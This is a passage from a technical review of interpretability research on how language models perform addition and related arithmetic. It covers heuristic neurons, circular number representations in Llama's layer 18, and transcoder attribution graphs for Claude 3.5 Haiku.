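The researchers used the classifiers' weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To make the model answer 137 instead of the correct 136 on "120 + 16 =", they set the top 50 neurons for a last digit of 6 to zero, and the top 50 for a last digit of 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

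Across all pairs of digits, this produced the intended last digit 81.4 per cent of the time and the intended tens digit 68.1 per cent of the time. It produced the intended hundreds digit only 39.0 per cent of the time, even with 100 neurons. When the researchers supplied the right digit, the same method also corrected 213 of 388 wrong answers.

The neurons that look like detectors for separate digits may also be parts of a circular representation. Changing the last digit to one of its neighbors worked 96 per cent of the time on average, counting 9 and 0 as neighbors, while changing it to the digit five steps away worked only 62 per cent of the time. Changing a 9 to a 0 worked in 99.4 per cent of cases, even though those digits are the farthest apart on a number line. Du and colleagues noticed that changes to distant digits succeed less often and suggest that this may be related to the helix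 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

The control is less precise outside this setting. The average success rate for the last digit was 49.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B and 42.3 per cent in Llama 3 70B. For subtraction in Llama 3 8B, it was 61.4 per cent with 150 neurons. Even with 640 neurons, the classifiers did not reach 90 per cent for subtraction, and Du and colleagues suspect that subtraction needs a different set of rules.

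### The same sum in symbols, words and code

All these experiments used sums written in symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether a model uses the same neurons when the calculation appears in a word problem or in Python code. They studied three Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights, and arranged every prompt so that the answer was the next token.

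For each operation and format, the researchers chose 200 problems that the model solved correctly, except in division, where there were too few different answers. They used half of the problems to find the 200 most important neurons per layer and the other half for testing. In Llama 3 8B, 784 neurons were on all three lists for addition, about a quarter of each list. If the lists were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one neuron to be on all three.

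The shared neurons perform much of the arithmetic computation. When Naganna and colleagues set all other neurons in the later layers to their mean values, addition and subtraction came close to full faithfulness once the lists contained between 100 and 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed longer lists. Removing only the shared neurons reduced faithfulness quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both tests left the attention heads and the earlier MLP layers intact.

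They also looked at calculations that the model got right in one format but wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

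Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. The experiment supports the view that the model represents the answer in the same way across formats. It is weaker evidence about where the failures begin, because the copied activations come from layers in which the successful run has already worked out the answer. Copying them would repair the answer even if the failure began earlier, with attention bringing the wrong operands to the last token.

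The rules are less stable across formats than the neurons. Using the original procedure with its threshold of 0.6, the researchers labeled 594 of the 784 shared addition neurons. For addition, 53.9 per cent of the neurons had exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6 per cent. Both figures are far above what shuffled labels would give. Still, averaged over the four operations, most of the shared neurons change at least one label when the format changes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron stores one fixed rule.

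### Does a sum of rules amount to an algorithm?

On their paper's project page, Nikankin and colleagues argue that their results across Pythia's training make a separate algorithmic mechanism unlikely. This is a reasonable conclusion about a second mechanism that uses other neurons, but it does not rule out that the heuristic neurons are themselves the parts of an algorithm.

In the small network that adds modulo 59, a researcher who studied the neurons one by one could write down a partial rule for each, and could ruin the network's accuracy by removing those neurons. But the list of rules would not show that the neurons together approximate an integral.

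Many of the rules in Llama could likewise be partial descriptions of waves. A neuron that fires for even results responds to the peaks of a wave with period 2, and one that fires for a particular remainder after division by 5 responds to those of a wave with period 5. A range of 30 numbers could be the peak of a much longer wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark used such waves to describe the important addition neurons in GPT-J, which both groups studied. *Arithmetic in the Wild* sorts a small set of Llama's addition neurons by period. The rule for multiples of 13 does not fit the decimal periods, so waves are unlikely to explain every neuron, at least in multiplication.

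The labels also leave out much of the calculation. For symbolic addition in Llama 3 8B, Naganna and colleagues found that about four fifths of the labels concern the result and only one fifth concern the operands. But linear probes can read the answer from the residual stream from layer 16 onwards, so a neuron in layer 31 that fires for results between 250 and 300 may depend on a result that earlier layers have computed. Its rule would describe how the model turns the result into logits rather than how it adds.

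Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modular Arithmetic* that the rules belong to a more organized process that handles each digit separately. For each digit position, they selected the MLP neurons whose activations best distinguish the digit pairs to be added there. They then replaced the activations of one position's neurons with those from another sum. For example, when they copied the units neurons' activations from "261 + 512 =" into "347 + 231 =", the answer changed from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, the targeted digit changed to the other sum's digit and the rest of the answer stayed the same in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds.

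Some of these neurons look just like heuristic neurons. One in the units group fires for even results, and one in the hundreds group fires for results from 900 to 999. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that such rules may be fragments of a digit-by-digit calculation, but they call their analysis of single neurons small and qualitative. On average, about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to one of their groups. Because the groups include so many neurons, the copying experiment reveals little about how the model calculates each digit, though it does show that the digits are largely separable.

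*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds evidence for heuristics in a related task but notes that a model can use both heuristics and exact calculation.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined the categories, and that the model may use abstractions people don't recognize. They say the unlabeled neurons may also belong to the bag of heuristics. They also note that the models they studied read and write several digits as one token. People's methods for written arithmetic depend on separating the digits, so a model with single-digit tokens might work differently.

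A stricter test of the rules would replace each neuron's activation with the value its rule predicts, then measure how many sums the model still gets right. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this with their wave formulas for GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues instead measured faithfulness with the selected neurons' real activations, so their high scores show that a small share of the neurons is enough for arithmetic, but not that the rules predict those neurons' activations well enough to replace them.

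## Twenty-eight neurons that add in one layer of Llama

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step at which GPT-J turns two numbers on circles into their sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, a large part of this step happens in the MLP of layer 18, where 28 of the 14,336 neurons do most of that computation. Sheridan Feucht, Tal Haklay and colleagues describe these neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (ICML 2026).

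Feucht and colleagues began with calendar questions, such as "What month is six months after August?" They conclude that Llama counts August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then translates 14 into February. Llama could instead have started at August on a circle of twelve months and gone half a turn further. That had seemed likely because language models store months and weekdays on circles, and small networks trained on modular addition also work with circles that fit their modulus.

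Llama's mistakes suggest that it doesn't add months or hours on a circle. It answers every months question correctly when the sum is at most 12, but only 55 per cent of them when the sum is larger and the count has to start again at January. For hours on the 24-hour clock, the figures are 100 and 61 per cent. If Llama were adding on a circle, going from November to March would be no harder than going from January to May. Llama is also poor at explicit questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod 12?", so it doesn't seem to have a general method for modular addition.

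### Finding the directions that carry a number

Ordinary activation patching copies a whole vector and everything in it. To copy only the starting month, or only the number of months to add, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one chosen quantity. If the columns of a matrix R are these directions, the intervention is

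new vector = old vector + R × (Rᵀ × source vector − Rᵀ × old vector)

This replaces the old vector's coordinates along the chosen directions with the source vector's and leaves its other coordinates unchanged. The search adjusts R, but not the model, until copying the quantity has the intended effect. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make Llama answer December.

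For each task, the researchers trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512 others, using at most 16 directions. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer when they intervened at the last token in layer 18:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Number to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
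| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Immediately after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month drops by about 80 points. So the two inputs are available separately before this MLP, which largely merges them into an answer.

The results are less clear for plain addition, where the researchers could separate the operands only about 60 per cent of the time. They suggest that Llama has already partly combined the operands by this point. That is plausible, because attention delivers the operands in layers 15 and 16, so MLP layers before this one could have started combining them.

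The circular representation of weekdays does not appear to be used here. Probes detect it at the weekday's token throughout the model, but cannot reliably detect it at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer has started to form.

### Copying a sum into a question about months

A search that adjusts directions until an intervention works may find directions that work for the wrong reason. Copying between tasks is a harder test, because the researchers had fitted the directions for each task separately. They ran "6 + 8 =", copied the sum into a months question at layer 18, and checked whether Llama answered February. Llama gave the right month for the copied sum about as often as it answers months questions correctly without intervention. The transfer also worked at least 40 per cent of the time for weekdays and hours.

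Copying vectors in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition, tended to make Llama answer 14. For month questions whose answer was March, the copied vectors produced 3 when the original sum was 3 and 15 when it was 15. The copying never made a month more likely as the answer to the addition.

The months questions that Llama gets wrong are the most revealing. Twenty months after October is June, and the intermediate sum is 10 + 20 = 30. Copying from a wrongly answered question into an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month. Feucht and colleagues left the question of how Llama does this conversion for future work.

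Copying from months also raised the probability of a number 100 larger than the predicted answer. When the predicted answer was 14, for example, 114 became more likely too, and sometimes the larger number was the more likely of the two. Even with these larger numbers counted as successes, the prediction held in only a little over 60 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that months questions never require the hundreds digit, because the sums are small. 14 and 114 are easy to confuse because they lie at the same point on every circle. Ordinary addition has to supply something else that distinguishes them, which a months question apparently leaves out.

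Weekdays fit the account less well. Sums copied from weekday questions came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In a later experiment, the best results came from counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

### Choosing the neurons and sorting them by period

To find the neurons that write the sum, the researchers compared each output vector v in layer 18 with the 16 directions that carry the answer to an addition. Their score is the share of the vector's length that lies within those directions:

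ω = |Rᵀv| / |v|

A random vector in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would score about 0.06. The researchers looked at the distribution and set the threshold at 0.4, which left 28 neurons. With the directions for the other tasks, the same threshold selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one neuron for hours are among the 28.

The neurons were selected without regard to period, but they turned out to fall into groups by period. Each neuron's activation, averaged over all additions with the same result, rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The researchers had also trained linear probes to read the sine and cosine of the sum for many periods, and each neuron's output vector lines up best with the probes for its own period. Output vectors from different groups are at right angles, so one group's output does not interfere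 with the others.

### How a gated neuron combines two inputs

A neuron in Llama reads the stream h with two weight vectors, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u. Its activation is

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons are "split", meaning the gate reads mainly one input and the up vector mainly the other. In neuron 8887, from the period-5 group, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00. The up vector responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as 6 or 11. The neuron multiplies the two responses, so it is most active when both conditions hold.

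This arrangement could supply the products that the Clock algorithm needs. Suppose a neuron's gate reads cos α and its up vector reads cos β, where α and β are the operands' angles. The neuron then computes SiLU(cos α) cos β, which is not quite the product needed. But SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) is exactly x, so two neurons with opposite gate vectors, opposite output vectors and the same up vector together add exactly cos α cos β to the stream. Each circle needs four such products for the cosine and sine of the sum, except the period-2 circle, which needs one because its sines are all zero. An exact Clock built this way for six circles would need 21 products, and so 42 neurons. Llama has 28 above the threshold, so it may approximate the products, use a scheme that needs fewer neurons, or rely on neurons below the threshold.

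The remaining neurons are mixed, with both vectors reading both inputs, and on plain addition all 28 are of this type. Mixed neurons can produce the angle of the sum by another route. If both vectors read the midpoint of the operands' positions on a circle, then apart from the effect of SiLU their product is

A cos(θ + φ) × A cos(θ + χ) = ½A² × [cos(α + β + φ + χ) + cos(φ − χ)]

Here θ is the angle halfway between α and β, A is cos((α − β)/2), and φ and χ are fixed phases. The product contains the doubled angle α + β, which the Pizza algorithm obtains with absolute values, so Llama may be closer to the Pizza than to the Clock when it adds plain numbers. On the Pizza route, but not the Clock route, a group's output should shrink when the operands lie nearly opposite each other on its circle. We can't tell which route a neuron follows just from knowing that it is mixed.

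### Following 18 + 4 through the groups

Feucht and colleagues plot the groups' outputs for the question of what time it will be four hours after 18:00. They draw each neuron's output vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, as an arrow on the circle for its period. In each of the four groups shown, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the arrows add up to one that points to the position of 22.

On the period-5 circle, the neurons' contributions have to add up to an arrow at 144°, but no single contribution has to point there. In an invented example, an arrow of length 0.6 at 72° and an arrow of length 1 at 180° add up to an arrow at 145°. Neighboring positions are 72° apart, so a one-degree error doesn't matter.

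The numbers 2 and 22 have the same position on all four of these circles, so something else has to rule out 2 a.m. The two neurons with period 100 matter only for plain addition, so the period-50 group and other layers probably do this.

### Removing and keeping the 28 neurons

The researchers then set the 28 activations to zero, or kept them and set all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero. They also tried reversing the sign of the 28. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

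| Task | Intact | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | The 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 |
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 |
| Months, adding 13 to 24 | 64.9 | 70.8 | 23.6 | 16.3 |

Removing these 28 neurons lowers addition accuracy by about 70 percentage points, while removing the other 14,308 lowers it by about 8. This is strong evidence that the list contains the right neurons within layer 18. All the other layers remained intact, however, so the result does not mean that the 28 neurons can add with 86 per cent accuracy by themselves. Without them, accuracy is still 24 per cent, far above the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing, so other layers must be able to do part of the addition.

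Reversing the neurons is worse than removing them because it gives later layers wrong and contradictory information about the sum, rather than too little. Reversal rotates each group's arrow by half a turn, which moves the sum by 5 on the period-10 circle and by 50 on the period-100 circle.

Most of the 8 points lost when only the 28 neurons remain come from sums in which both numbers are large. The researchers infer that their threshold missed some neurons with long periods. The 28 neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions, with one exception. Llama was 39.5 per cent accurate on a question about a flight some hours away. Its accuracy fell to 20.3 per cent with only the 28 kept, slightly below the 23.0 per cent it reached with them removed.

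Removing a single group of neurons should produce a particular kind of mistake, and removing the period-2 group does. This group has two neurons, which push the stream in opposite directions. One fires for an even number plus an odd one, and the other fires only for two even numbers. When Feucht and colleagues set just these two neurons to zero, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbors, as the Clock's score predicts.

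### What the circles do not account for

The steering experiments provide weaker support. The researchers changed the stream after layer 18, leaving the neurons alone, and moved the sum to a new position on each circle that their probes had found. Averaged over many prompts, the model's answers changed to match the new position, even for months and hours, although the probes had been trained only on additions. But this required making the circles ten times their natural size. Even at that strength, most changes failed to shift the answer to "three months after January" as intended, while most worked for "seven months after January". In Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the researchers call their story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

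*Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026) independently repeated much of this work. Its probes found the same six periods at layer 18. Steering with circles at five times their natural size, rather than ten, raised the success rate from 45 to 65 per cent for weekdays and from 66 to 79 per cent for months. So steering at a factor of ten fails partly because it overshoots, but natural-sized circles still don't seem to be enough.

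Yudin then removed the twelve probe directions, a sine and a cosine for each period, from the stream at layer 18. Accuracy on addition fell only from 92 to 86 per cent. Newly trained probes could still read the circles from what was left, and this worked for two more rounds of removal and retraining, until about 36 directions were gone. A probe can read a signal without using every direction that carries it. This may be why removing the 28 neurons does much more damage than removing the probes' directions. It also means the twelve directions don't fully describe what the neurons write.

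In a further test, Yudin trained new probes at each layer and removed the directions they found at that layer. Doing this at layer 18, 19 or 20 alone lowered accuracy on weekdays from 69 to about 25 per cent, which suggests that more than one layer is involved in the addition. However, the earlier removal at layer 18 had lowered weekday accuracy by only two points. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the two sets of probes found quite different directions.

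These findings concern one model, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models have the same neurons. Yudin has preliminary evidence that Qwen 2.5 7B has only a partial version of the mechanism, and that probes on it work well for periods 2 and 100.

### A rule of thumb that is also part of an angle

The labeling program of Nikankin and colleagues would give a remainder rule to a neuron that fires when a sum leaves 2 after division by 5. If the neuron's output vector points to 144° on the period-5 circle, it is also one of the vectors that together produce the angle of the sum. Five such neurons, one for each remainder, would put every sum at exactly the right angle, and describing them as five rules or as a circle would be equally correct.

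The distinction between calculating and memorizing matters little for short periods. Two numbers can have only 25 combinations of remainders after division by 5, and a handful of neurons like 8887 can cover them case by case. With period 100 there are 10,000 combinations, too many for two neurons to store as a table, but a few products of waves can handle them. The two accounts therefore differ mainly for long periods, where the evidence is also weakest because the threshold seems to have missed some of the neurons involved.

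The evidence from Llama supports the algorithmic view more strongly than the evidence from GPT-J did. Researchers know where Llama combines the inputs, and the neurons there have a structure that multiplies. Gating seems to help these neurons combine positions on circles, though Kantamneni and Tegmark had suspected that it might let Llama add in some other way. Llama also represents the sum as a separate quantity, which researchers can transfer from a question about months into an addition.

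The neurons in layer 18 don't fit well with the description of a "bag" of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues call the heuristics unrelated, but these neurons fall into groups, and each neuron's output makes sense only alongside the others in its group. "Unordered" is still literally true, because arrows add up to the same total in any order.

Those who argue that Llama adds with an algorithm cannot claim that it carries out the trigonometric identities. An exact product of cosines would treat two odd numbers the same as two even ones, because both sums are even. But as the researchers describe them, neither of the two parity neurons fires for two odd numbers. The neurons look more like two incomplete rules that the rest of the model compensates for.

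Nikankin and colleagues called Fourier features a partial view of how models do arithmetic, and argued that many heuristics rely on these features along with others. Much of their argument still holds, because most of the neurons they labeled are in later layers than the 28, and the findings in layer 18 do not explain those later neurons.

The digit-by-digit calculation that Baeumel and colleagues propose only partly fits layer 18, because the period-20 group doesn't correspond to a single digit. A number's remainder after division by 20 depends on both its last digit and whether its tens digit is odd.

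Part of the disagreement is about what "heuristic" means. Nikankin and colleagues identify heuristics by when neurons fire, whereas *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* defines them from the structure of the task, before looking inside any model. The neurons of a perfect Clock could count as heuristics under the first definition, but under the second, a model uses heuristics only if its answers follow a shortcut instead of the correct rule. Llama gets about 95 per cent of its additions right, and when it gets a month wrong, the underlying sum is often correct. For small sums, the second definition therefore favors the view that Llama uses an algorithm.

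For the other operations, the heuristics account has lost no ground, because Feucht and colleagues did not study subtraction, multiplication or division.

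## Addition described with learned sparse features

The accounts so far start from the model's own neurons or from periods that researchers looked for. In two papers from March 2025, researchers at Anthropic instead trained a second network to imitate a model's MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret, then traced how those units lead to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Both papers use the sum 36 + 59 as an example.

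### Training a network to imitate the MLP layers

The second network is a transcoder. It receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, but it has far more units than the layer has neurons, and only a few of them are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders that each imitate one layer. In the cross-layer transcoder that Anthropic used, each unit, called a feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. At layer k, the features have the activations

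a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) × x(k))

where x(k) is the residual stream and the matrix E(k) holds the features' reading weights. JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and replaces the rest with zero. The imitation of the MLP output at layer m is

ŷ(m) = Σ D(k→m) × a(k), summed over the layers k from 1 to m

where D(k→m) holds the vectors that features in layer k write to layer m.

Training adjusts these weights to reduce two penalties, while the language model stays fixed. One penalty is the squared difference between the real and the imitated MLP outputs. The other grows with the number and strength of the active features, so a feature should be active only where it reduces the first penalty by more than it adds to the second. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.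 Researchers outside Anthropic can train smaller transcoders with the open software library *CLT-Forge* (2026), which reports 70 to 80 per cent explained variance on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model with transcoder features. The resulting network predicted the same most likely next token as the original model on only about half of the test prompts, partly because small errors in early layers grow in later ones. To study a particular prompt, they therefore recorded the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder output at every layer and position, and added it back as a constant error term. They also fixed the attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values on that prompt. These corrections guarantee that the network gives exactly the model's output on that prompt, so the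 match is no evidence that its features work as the model does.

### What an attribution graph shows

In the corrected network, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, from the tokens and from the error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

which is the activation of s times a weight that is constant for the prompt. A neuron's direct contribution to a logit has the same form.

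Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the arrows and nodes that most influence the answer. This removes about nine tenths of the nodes, including features, and reduces the explained behavior by about 20 per cent. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

The error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so a graph cannot trace influences back through them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. The attention weights are also fixed, so a graph shows what a head moved from a token but not why the head attended to it. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, now offers a version for Qwen3-1.7B in which attention has its own features. The lack of an explanation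 for attention probably matters less for short sums, since the models in earlier sections use attention mainly to fetch the operands.

### How Haiku gets from 36 and 59 to 95

The full prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To see what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of this form with numbers from 0 to 99. They then drew an operand plot for each feature, a grid with one operand on each axis and color showing the feature's activation at the equals sign. A feature that depends on one operand produces horizontal or vertical stripes. A feature that depends on the sum produces diagonal stripes, because the sum is constant along each diagonal. A feature that responds only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9 produces a regular grid of dots.

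For these sums, the plot describes the feature completely. The researchers had earlier relied on examples from ordinary text, where a 5 tended to come next, and had mistaken a feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that represents results ending in 5.

The graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the size of the sum. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for the pair 6 and 9, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the least precise size path, a feature for adding a number near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. Another path estimates the size somewhat more precisely.

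The paths meet in the later layers. A last digit of 5 fits 85, 95 and 105, and a size near 92 fits about a dozen numbers. Together they single out 95, if the estimate is off by less than 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs, such as 6 and 9, lookup table features because they work like entries in an addition table. They also show why the graph needs an intermediate step like this. Suppose a feature fires when a weighted sum of separate information about each operand exceeds a threshold, and it fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The weighted sums for these two problems have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same numbers appear in the same positions. The feature must therefore also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no such feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. The four-term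 argument against writing cos(α + β) as f(α) + g(β) works the same way.

This constraint applies to the transcoder regardless of which model it imitates. Gated neurons like Llama's don't have this constraint because they multiply two weighted sums. A transcoder might need several lookup features to describe one multiplication in a model with such neurons.

The lookup features combine the operands' last digits, a kind of step that the bag of heuristics left unexplained. The fixed weights between Haiku's features show that the same mechanism extends beyond 36 + 59. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call the mechanism a "graph of heuristics", in which simple rules about the operands feed more specific rules about the result.

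### Testing the paths in the real model

A graph describes the corrected imitation, so its arrows are only hypotheses about Haiku. To test them, the researchers reversed the sign of a group of features' activations, made the corresponding change to the real model's MLP outputs, and observed the effect on other features and on the answer:

| Features reversed | Effect on the answer, normally 95 |
|---|---|
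| Number ending in 6 | 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | 91 |
| Lookup feature for 6 and 9 | Spreads over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | Spreads over a wider range |

Reversing the features for either last digit suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Reversing the features for the operands' rough size did the opposite. This is good evidence that the paths are largely separate, and it fits the results from GPT-2-XL, where filtering out long periods disrupted the size of the answer but not its last digit.

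The particular wrong answers are harder to interpret. The answer 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, but it gives 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such coincidences.

Reversal is also a strong intervention. The researchers often had to use it because setting features to zero changed the output too little, probably since the features capture only part of each mechanism. The method also guarantees some of the agreement with the graph, because with attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on the next follows almost automatically from the weights. A better test is whether the effects further along and on the answer match the graph. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing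 it. When the researchers disturbed the imitation and the real model in the same way, the changes were similar one layer later but differed considerably more after several layers.

The graph may also show fewer steps than the model takes. A cross-layer feature can write to many later layers, so it can replace a chain of similar features. This makes graphs easier to read, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how it can mislead. In a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder turned multi-step computations into sums of one-step computations that gave the same results. The sequence from last digits to lookup feature to result might therefore be a shortened version of what Haiku does.

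### The same feature in a list of references

Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fired where an observation had started at minute 6. Judging by earlier observations, this one would last about 39 minutes, and the next number in the table was its end time, minute 45.

It also fired in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. If a journal publishes one volume a year starting in 1960, volume 36 appears in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this prediction contained five features also seen in plain sums, along with features related to the journal's founding year. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence for the feature's role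 than the reversals, because the researchers could predict the new final digit from 9 + 9 = 18.

Haiku can also use a sum without giving it as the answer. It completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but they also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. They do this only when other features indicate that a multiplication follows. Llama 3.1 8B seems to treat the sum in a question about months similarly.

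When the researchers asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1. They had it answer the sum in the same conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. In the written method, the tens digit depends on the carry. On the paths they traced, the estimate of 92 already includes the ten that a person would carry, and a separate calculation produces the last digit. Haiku's explanation therefore does not describe the mechanism they found. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to how a model learns each ability in training. It learns to explain addition by imitating written explanations, but it learns to add through whatever weights predict the right number. The graph is incomplete, so some form of carrying could still happen elsewhere in the model.

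### When a circle becomes a list

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers. A full table for last digits has 55 entries if the order of the numbers doesn't matter, while the Clock algorithm covers them all with one rule for adding angles. But a transcoder could produce such a table of features even if the model represented numbers on a circle, because its training penalizes active features, not the total number of features.

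Suppose a network has to reconstruct the points of a circle of radius 1 by adding up features, each a fixed direction scaled by an activation that can't be negative. Three features 120° apart can reconstruct every point exactly, but most points need two of them at once. If only one feature can be active, the error is the sine of the angle between the point and the nearest feature's direction. Keeping this error below 0.1 takes 32 evenly spaced features, each covering a small arc. A strong penalty on activity therefore favors using many features instead of three.

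Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, make a similar argument about sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a vector from a few active features instead of imitating a layer. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can vary roughly independently across places, so the pair is reducible. A point on a circle is irreducible because its sine and cosine depend on each other and are both nonzero at most angles.

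If a dictionary splits such a feature into many pieces, the pieces should point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues grouped the features of existing autoencoders by this similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small, they recovered circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on their measure of irreducibility. They also recovered the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B. So a list of features can still contain the circle. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

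They also tested whether models use the circles. In prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved the starting day to another position on its circle and set the rest of the vector at that token to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector did. The experiment shows that the model uses the circle to identify the starting day, but not that it does the addition on the circle. The result is therefore compatible with Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B later adds ordinary numbers.

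The space between two days on the circle may not represent time. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday in Mistral 7B, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

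They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. If they are right, a list of seven features loses little about weekdays except their order. The circle explains more than the list only if the model uses the circular shape, for example by rotating it.

### Counting characters in a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku does rotate such a shape in a task where it has to count. When text has a fixed line width, the model must predict where the next line break comes. It does this by tracking how many characters the current line contains and comparing this number with the width of earlier lines. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes this computation both with sparse features and with curves.

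The researchers found ten features for the number of characters so far in the line. Each covers a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strength shows where the count lies between them. The researchers also averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six directions account for 95 per cent of their variance. The ten features reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks. When the researchers replaced only the coordinates along the six directions with those for another count, Haiku changed its prediction about where to break the line.

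The next step is much simpler to describe with the curve than with features. Some attention heads compare the current count with the line width, which the model represents on another curve. The heads' weights rotate the curves relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full, whatever the line width is. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. Describing the same operation with features requires a separate weight for every pair of a count feature and a width feature.

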